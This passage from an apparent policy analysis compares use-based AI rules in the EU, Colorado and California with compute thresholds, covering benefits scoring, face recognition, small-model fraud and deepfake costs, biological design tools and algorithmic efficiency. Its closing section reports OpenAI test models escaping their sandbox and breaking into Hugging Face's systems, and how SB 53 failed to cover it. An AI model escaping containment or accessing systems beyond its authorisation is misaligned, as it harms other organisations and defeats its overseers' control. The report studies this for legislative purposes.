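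These examples don't settle the matter, because the guidelines they accompany are a draft and even the final version will not be binding (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, and the draft appeared in May, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final text.

The dates leave a larger gap. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, but public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design first. The office could therefore run the model for more than three and a half years (the original Dutch model ran for about six and a half) before it had to examine the data for bias or assess the effect on claimants.

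Data protection law would apply from the first day. The Dutch data protection authority used it to condemn the original model, but only after the tax authority had stopped running the model, which was too late to help the families. Even full compliance with the AI Act would not have changed the harsh repayment rules.

In Colorado, the model would produce a score that influences decisions about public benefits, so it seems to fall within the new law. But the statute excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and a benefits office could argue that this is the model's purpose. A claimant might answer that the model looked for all kinds of mistakes, most of them innocent. The law applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a public agency, although the law would probably not mention public benefits if it covered no public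 programmes.

If the law did apply, the office would have to explain the model's part in each refusal and offer a proper review, but it would not have to test whether the model treated non-citizens worse. A claimant couldn't sue under the new law, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give an offender 60 days to fix the problem before going to court. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

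Older American law fills part of this gap. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires states to offer a hearing before they cut off welfare payments. That right is harder to use when neither the claimant nor the caseworker can explain why the computer selected the case.

### Police face recognition under European and Colorado law

The EU's best-known restriction on face recognition would not apply to the search that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest, because searching an old photograph is not "real-time" identification. The restriction covers only real-time identification in public places, where police scan a crowd as it passes. Police need permission from a court or independent authority to do this, and they must be looking for a missing person, a serious threat or a suspect in a serious crime. The EU's ban on scraping faces from the internet would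 apply to some suppliers' databases, but not to one made up of mugshots or driving-licence photos.

The search would instead fall on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists among its draft examples a system that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera on private property. Police would have to use the system under human oversight and could not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output.

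The Act requires police to get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, when they use such a system to find a particular person who is already a suspect or a convict. It waives this requirement when police first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, and most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States began with this kind of search. The Act also requires two people to confirm a match, but a government can exempt the police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule against relying solely on the software might not have helped Williams either, since the detectives could have pointed out that they had compared the photographs themselves.

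Some related police software is outside the high-risk category. The Commission's examples include software that sorts faces within the material from one crime scene without checking them against an outside database, and software that follows a fleeing suspect by clothing and body outline. These exclusions are reasonable where nobody's identity is at stake, though tracking someone by their clothing is still surveillance. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. As with benefits, the high-risk duties for a system already in use may not apply until August 2030. Until then, a separate data protection law allows European police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

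Colorado's new law doesn't protect a person in Williams's position, because policing isn't one of its covered subjects and an arrest is not a decision about access to a service. A 2022 Colorado statute on government use of face recognition forbids police to treat a match as the only basis for probable cause, the evidence they need for an arrest. That offers some protection, but unlike Detroit's settlement, it doesn't stop police from relying on a match and a photo line-up together.

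Colorado's legislators considered going further this year. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Colorado General Assembly's staff, lists three bills that would have restricted police access to identifying data, including one with broad rules on surveillance technology. The legislature postponed all three indefinitely, which in practice means it rejected them.

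### Whether use-based rules are losing ground

Critics of the two-layer argument reply that legislators have been weakening the second layer while building the first. The record since 2023 supports much of this criticism.

| Rule | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| EU high-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |
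| EU duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Started on time |
| Colorado's 2024 discrimination duties | February 2026 | Delayed, then repealed before they started |
| Illinois rules on AI at work | January 2026 | Started on time |
| California SB 53, for frontier developers | January 2026 | Started on time |

The European Union said it delayed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards weren't ready and national authorities didn't yet exist. Those problems were real, but the new timetable also gives suppliers an exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For private uses such as hiring, this exemption has no end date. Suppliers now have a year to get their products onto the market,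 and a reason to avoid improving them significantly afterwards. The law firm Steptoe points out that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 law, SB24-205, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The state first moved the start date from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that singled out the Colorado law and told agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. xAI, the developer of Grok-3, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case in support of the company (Mondaq; Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

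On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as a central change. The 2024 duties never applied to anyone, and the replacement could also start late, because xAI's case was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote.

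The new Colorado law is stronger than the old one in some respects. It covers simpler software, and the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that it drops the earlier exemption for small businesses. Holland & Knight (2026) point to a new liability provision, under which the developer and the user of a system can both be responsible for a breach of the state's existing discrimination laws, each according to its share of the fault. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void. These rules could encourage a company like SafeRent to test its score more carefully, even without a direct duty to test.

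Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or its makers failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban is based on use, so it applies to a small image model as much as to a large one. The same amending law gives more organisations a legal basis to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check their systems for bias, but doesn't oblige them to do so.

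California is an even clearer exception, because it has a compute threshold and has continued to pass laws about ordinary uses of AI. Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025, but on 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and the main business lobby opposed it.

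Rules for frontier models have also had setbacks, such as the veto of SB 1047 and New York's cut in penalties. Trump ended federal compute reporting on the same day he ended the civil-rights instructions. Some attempts to override state law threatened both frontier rules and the laws that cover smaller systems. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have covered laws on frontier models and on hiring software. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

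The uneven progress could also have a simpler explanation than a preference for frontier risks. The American frontier laws place their main duties on a handful of companies, while Colorado's 2024 law affected employers, landlords, lenders and insurers across the state, and the EU's high-risk rules need standards for everything from lifts to exam software. More companies have a reason to fight these broader laws, and governments have to prepare far more before enforcing them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's change of course with a wider worry about overregulation, citing the European delay and Trump's campaign against state laws.

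Colorado has never enacted a compute threshold, so it is also poor evidence that such thresholds displace civil-rights rules. Illinois has both a threshold law and one of the stronger rules on AI in the workplace.

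## Fraud, deepfakes and biological design with small models

Rules on hiring or benefits assume that the user is an employer or agency that a regulator can find. Someone who clones voices to steal money is already breaking the law and won't comply with a requirement to carry out an impact assessment. Deliberate misuse is therefore the hardest case for use-based rules, and regulating the model itself looks most attractive there. Security researchers share the civil-rights critics' concern about small models when the misuse is deliberate.

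The harm from deepfakes and voice cloning is well documented. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But there is little systematic data on how often criminals use such material, partly because many victims are too embarrassed to report the crime. Investigators also rarely disclose which model a criminal used, so nobody knows how much of this crime involves small models.

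### What a campaign needs

The most direct evidence about small models comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by Prateek Puri, a researcher at the American research institute RAND. Puri took more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, probably between 2024 and 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would make small models look more useful than they are.

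Puri then estimated the computing power needed for four kinds of attack, using real cases to set the scale. The phishing campaign would send about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks, and was based on a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The disinformation campaign was modeled on a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The third campaign would produce about 100,000 fake nude images, roughly the number of times people downloaded DeepNude, a program for making them, in its first week in 2019. The last was a phone scam in which software transcribes the victim's words, writes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice within seconds.

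For each campaign, Puri measured how many operations open models needed to produce an image, a piece of text or a clip of speech, and added them up. Puri repeated the calculation with different message lengths, image qualities and language model sizes, up to 30 billion parameters. Puri then widened the ranges tenfold at each end to allow for steps the simulation had left out and for more efficient software.

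A single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could supply enough compute for most of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

This shows that an attacker could afford to produce the material, but not that the attack would succeed. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, which may be the hardest part. Matching the number of posts in the Brexit campaign also doesn't show how many votes the posts would change.

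Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models below 30 billion parameters can carry out all four campaigns. The evidence is strongest for faces and voices, since people correctly identified fakes from small models only about 60% of the time. In a study of political messages, a model with 7 billion parameters was as persuasive as many larger ones, although Bengio and colleagues report that persuasiveness generally increases with scale. The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a much more capable model in its day, but Puri argues that several small open models have since overtaken it in a ranking based on users' votes.

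### Why a lower limit would hit legitimate users first

If these attacks need so little computation, a government could try setting a lower limit. Puri tested that idea by estimating the computation needed for five ordinary jobs.

| Ordinary job | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 10^14 to 10^15 |
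| Recognising objects from a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri concludes that each of these jobs needs more computation than any harmful campaign. If that were right, any limit low enough to stop the attackers would also stop all five legitimate users.

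The study's own figures don't support quite such a strong conclusion. Puri's disinformation campaign involves 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, that gives:

Lowest: 2 × (2 × 10^9) × 50,000 × 50 = 10^16 operations

Highest: 2 × (3 × 10^10) × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^17 operations

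Even the lowest figure is well above the estimates for the call centre and the email filter, but the filter's estimate contains an arithmetic mistake. If a thousand employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the total is 10 million tokens, not the study's 800,000. Correcting this raises the filter's total to about 10^16, about the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

Even the weaker conclusion, that harmful and legitimate uses overlap, is enough to show that a simple limit would not work. A cap just below 10^16 operations would stop the disinformation campaign, but it would also stop the protein research, the recommendation system and the car. It would not stop the phone scam, because writing one reply in a call with a cloned voice takes at most about 2 × 10^12 operations. Legitimate users would also be easier to catch, because a company or laboratory that rents chips leaves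 a billing record, while a fraudster can run a downloaded model on a home computer.

Almost all of these figures are for inference compute, which the threshold laws don't count. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a million times as much as the largest version of the disinformation campaign. Meta only had to train the model once, and anyone who downloads it gets it for free. Puri's comparison therefore applies most directly to policies that restrict access to chips, such as export controls.

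Lowering a training-compute threshold would also fail. The EU would have to cut its threshold by a factor of about 14 to cover Llama 3 8B. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be low enough, but it would also cover hundreds of other models, and most of their developers have nothing to do with fraud. It would still miss much smaller systems that generate voices and images. One of the speech generators used in Puri's evidence has fewer than 10 million parameters.

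The duties would also fall on the wrong person. A developer can publish a safety framework and test its model carefully, but once the weights are public, a criminal can remove the safeguards and run the model without telling anyone. Some precautions before release do help, such as removing sexual content from training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly effective way to make fake intimate images harder to produce. But developers can do this with a model of any size, so there is no reason to require it only above a compute threshold.

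Puri accepts that restricting compute can limit attacks that do more harm at larger scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. But a scammer who needs only one convincing phone call is much harder to stop this way.

### The lower threshold for biology

Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for one specialised group of models, those trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, and the government doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it chose that figure. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), it repeated the figure without giving a reason and left biological models to "a separate survey".

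One likely reason for the lower threshold is that a model learns more about pathogens per operation from biological data than from ordinary text. Jeremie Harris gave this explanation in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. Another likely reason is that biological models were smaller. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one trained with more than 10^23 operations, the protein model xTrimoPGLM, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten below that number. The threshold was close to the largest training runs in biology, much as 10^26 was just beyond the largest runs for language models.

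Under both explanations, critics of compute thresholds are right that the same amount of training compute can imply very different risks in different fields. A regulator also needs to know what data a model was trained on. This matters even to people who care only about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised the state, similarly recommended against relying on training compute alone, partly because models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of it. California, New York and Illinois nevertheless have no lower compute threshold for biology models.

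### What the biological threshold missed

Many useful biological tools need far less computation than the threshold of 10^23 operations. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, give the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein shapes. Its developers trained it on eight chips for four weeks, using at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/270 of the threshold. That training would have cost around $10,000 in 2023. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would apply to a great many university laboratories.

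The order's word "primarily" also left a large loophole. Epoch AI calculated that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences while still training mostly on text. Such a model would have escaped both thresholds, even if it had learned more biology than a smaller specialised model whose developer had to report it.

Even Heim and Koessler were "uncertain" whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. They pointed out that specialised tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute and depend much more on the quality of their data. They thought a threshold might work better for large language models trained on biological sequences, but there was little research on how those models improve with scale.

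Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It concludes that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for biological capabilities, and may matter even less for misuse. Good data is usually harder to get than compute. Among the few models with a compute estimate, the estimates ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^23 would cover only models near the top of that range. About a fifth of the models were adapted from existing ones, which can take far less compute than training from scratch.

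The same survey found that about 95% of frontier language models had documented safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Most of those other models probably don't need safeguards, since designing a drug or predicting how a protein folds is rarely dangerous, but a small minority are a concern.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. It reports that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the leading tools had high potential for misuse, so the 61.5% works out at about eight tools out of thirteen. Even eight could matter, because a developer can't recall an open tool once people have copied it.

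It is still unclear how much these tools increase the risk of an attack. As of 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use one for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts still see laboratory skills, equipment and regulated materials as serious obstacles for novices.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and operate several specialised tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that if the greatest danger comes from a large model operating a small tool, a threshold at least makes the large model's developer test for that danger.

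The usual plan of using compute to select models for testing is hard to apply to small biological design tools. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, John Halstead points out that testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether it will repeat dangerous information that experts already know, while testing a biological design tool could mean creating new dangerous information. He suggests that governments start by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous capabilities.

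The European Commission's test for general-purpose models, set at 10^23 training operations, covers only those that generate language, images or video. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, warns that ESM3-large, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, may therefore fall outside the rules. The Commission can add smaller models to the systemic-risk class, but only if they are general-purpose. Hopkins suggests that the Commission could treat protein sequences as a kind of language, or recognise that some biological models can do a wide enough range of tasks to count as general-purpose.

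Other researchers propose controls based on training data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes overseeing biological models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with models that used less compute but learned from especially sensitive data. The largest specialised models in Epoch AI's survey used about a hundredth of that compute, so only the data criterion could cover them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends restricting access to a narrow set of the most dangerous pathogen data while leaving the vast majority open. Such data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, so it may be easier to control than computing power.

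### Remedies that fit these harms

An attacker can run a small model without using a cloud company, but usually still needs help from another business. A person who makes fake nudes may need an app and somewhere to post them. A fraudster needs a bank to move the money, and someone who designs a dangerous virus needs physical DNA, usually from a supplier. Rules for those businesses can work even if the attacker used very little computation.

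The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is the most direct rule against "nudification" apps. It should make them harder to sell openly, but it can't remove every copy. After DeepNude's original online repository closed, several other sites offered the program for download.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whatever software made the image, but other people may have saved the image before the victim can ask for its removal.

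Labels are a weaker remedy. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings raised people's success rate at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Skilled users can also remove many digital watermarks, especially when they control the model.

Fraud is illegal with or without AI. The main difficulty is finding the criminals, who may be in another country, so it can be more useful to place duties on the companies that handle the payments. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have generally had to reimburse people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. This gives the firms a financial reason to question suspicious payments, whether or not the caller used a cloned voice.

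The closest equivalent for biological design is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Halstead reports that some companies do this voluntarily and others don't, and argues that governments should make it compulsory.

The United States requires screening only for federally funded research, which leaves out laboratories that rely entirely on private money. The 2023 AI executive order introduced the requirement, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Trump revoked that order, but his later Executive Order 14292 renewed the requirement. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan then called for enforcement in place of voluntary assurances, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity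 Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Halstead warns that future design tools may produce dangerous sequences that don't resemble any known pathogen, so suppliers will also have to keep improving their checks.

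## How well training compute identifies the most capable models

Defenders of compute thresholds claim that a company can't build one of the world's most capable models without an enormous training run. They don't claim that a threshold would catch a phone scammer. If enormous training runs stop being necessary, thresholds will fail to identify the most capable models, which is the only purpose their defenders gave them.

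The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may no longer capture all of the most capable models. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of the year's leading models had been trained with less compute.

### Why more compute gives a better model

A language model lowers its prediction error by learning regularities in text. It learns the easy ones, such as spelling and common phrases, early in training. Others are rare and difficult, such as the physics that helps predict the last line of a worked problem. It takes more compute to train a model with more parameters, which can store more of these regularities, or to train a model on more tokens, which contain more examples of the rare ones.

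Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell very regularly as training compute rose, provided that developers divided the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A reduction of this size matters when the loss is already low, because the remaining errors are concentrated in difficult material, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge.

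The formula compares models built by the same method. A better method gives a lower loss for the same compute, and the formula can't predict when someone will invent one. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2026 both warned against judging models by a single number from training.

Better training methods weaken some compute thresholds more than others, depending on what legislators want to catch. If they want to catch every model that can help with a biological weapon, for example, the threshold becomes less effective each year, because developers need less compute to reach that capability. If they only want to catch the most capable models, the threshold can work despite a lot of progress. The largest training run still produces the best model as long as every company's methods improve at the same pace. Compute becomes a poor guide to which models are most capable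 when some companies get much more out of each operation than others.

### How fast developers are getting more efficient

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, compared more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

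The table extends those rates to December 2026, starting from Biden's executive order of October 2023.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed now to match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 5 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 months |

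On the central estimate, a developer could now match the kind of model Biden's officials had in mind with less than half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This estimate extrapolates three years beyond the data, and the original study measured loss on ordinary text, not the ability to write software or plan an attack. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date.

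More recent evidence is indirect. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. But companies were also spending more on compute during those years, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from efficiency.

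DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold.

Legislators should have expected this. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball compared compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow, so they accept the stricter rules. But compute costs money, so developers want to use less of it even without a law that gives them another reason to. Ball was right about this incentive, though he has since joined OpenAI.

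### Distillation, later training and inference

Distillation lets a developer reuse compute that somebody has already spent. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^26 FLOP. That model then writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, at about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a second model, with 30 billion parameters, on those answers takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total for the small model is about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the large one needed. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it can be far better than a model of its size trained only on ordinary text. The EU's preamble counts the computation that produced the answers, but even with that included, the small model is at a tenth of the European threshold.

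Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that somebody has to train the large model first, and that its developer will then have to comply with the law. This is true if the company sells the large model. If it keeps the large model for itself and releases only the small one, California's requirement to publish a report at release doesn't apply, because the released model is below the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered the small model, but legislators deleted that clause.

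Training after the main run can also make a model much more capable. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies slow AI development by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss and promising not to cross each limit until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later reinforcement learning.

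*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan used OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Training compute does better than loss on this point, because California and the EU both count reinforcement learning toward the total. It also does better on Kaplan's other two complaints. The first is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The second is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. A rule that counts all training compute creates much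 less of that pressure. But it still counts every operation equally, and the o1 and o3 results suggest that operations used for reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same number used for training on more text.

The laws leave out inference compute altogether. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

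1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 50,000 tokens per attempt needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for all 20 attempts, or one part in 500 million of the American threshold. Making repeated attempts works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Someone can run a program to see whether it crashes, but nobody can check so quickly whether a new recipe for a pathogen would work.

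Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a single attempt might take only 10^24 with enough repeated sampling and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari adds that software that gives a modest model tools and lasting memory can turn it into a powerful agent. The paper still treats training compute as "a useful pre-screen", which is reasonable because a laboratory can apply the same techniques to its largest models. Inference compute mainly weakens the assumption that a model below a given training-compute threshold must be safe.

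All of these methods have helped small models, which partly explains why Puri found such a sharp fall in the model size needed for a given test score. This doesn't show that a small model can lead the field. The important evidence on that question is about the leading models, and their developers had mostly kept it secret until December 2026.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected faster progress as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

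He gave no figures for individual models, which limits what anyone can conclude. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user backslashN reports a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Without that clarification, the statement might have meant little. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, and that an equally good model would need only about 10^26 with methods developed since. If so, the threshold only just covers the strongest Claude models.

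The figures also come from Anthropic itself. The company had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and investors would welcome evidence that it needs less computing power than its rivals. But the disclosure helps competitors and strengthens the case for regulating more of Anthropic's models, which makes it less likely that the company invented the figures.

How well a 10^26 FLOP threshold works depends on whether the duty falls on a company or on a model. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts training, a single model above the threshold. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The threshold still works for this duty, because Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million and it would need only one such model to be covered. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model.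 A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not count as a frontier model, even if it were among the best in the world.

Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order when some companies use compute more efficiently than others. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and company B trains one with 2 × 10^26, but A gets three times as much out of each operation. A's training run is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at B's efficiency, so A has the better model, but only B's model is above the American threshold. Anthropic thinks it is more efficient than its peers, although it can't see their figures.

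The disclosure is much weaker evidence against a 10^25 rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the American one. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models. But McCandlish didn't say that every leading Claude model had used more than 10^25, and "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 3 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24. On the central estimate of past efficiency gains, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for about 27 months of progress. At that rate, legislators who switched to 10^25 at the start of 2027 would be in much the same position again in the spring of 2029.

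The disclosure also weakens one practical argument for using compute, which is that outsiders can check it. Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Opus 4 used more than 10^26 was speculative. If McCandlish is right that people had been guessing too high, a regulator who relied on public estimates would have applied the law to the wrong models.

### Why SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, OpenAI models that the company was testing internally escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. IT之家 writes that McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation, but the statute and the reporting on the case suggest a different cause.

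SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | OpenAI's models attacked another company, and there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
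| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models were taking part in a test of their hacking skills |

Only the last category is open to much dispute. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests doesn't apply. The state would still have had to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also attributes the gap to the law's requirement of injury or catastrophic harm and its exclusion of safety evaluations. *California's first AI safety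 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The definition of an incident therefore excluded the case by itself. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, so it is unclear whether they exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even with a threshold of 10^20, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

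One of the models was unreleased, but none of the four categories depends on whether a model is on sale, so an injury caused by an unreleased frontier model would have been reportable. California's law also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But a company publishes its transparency report only when it releases a model, so the public can know very little about one still being tested.

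SB 1047 had the same compute threshold but would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Such incidents included cases in which a model acted without a user asking it to. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a fair chance of meeting that definition. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

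In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face case without any change to the compute threshold. It might not cover a model that escapes its test environment without affecting anyone else, though a regulator would surely want to know about that too.

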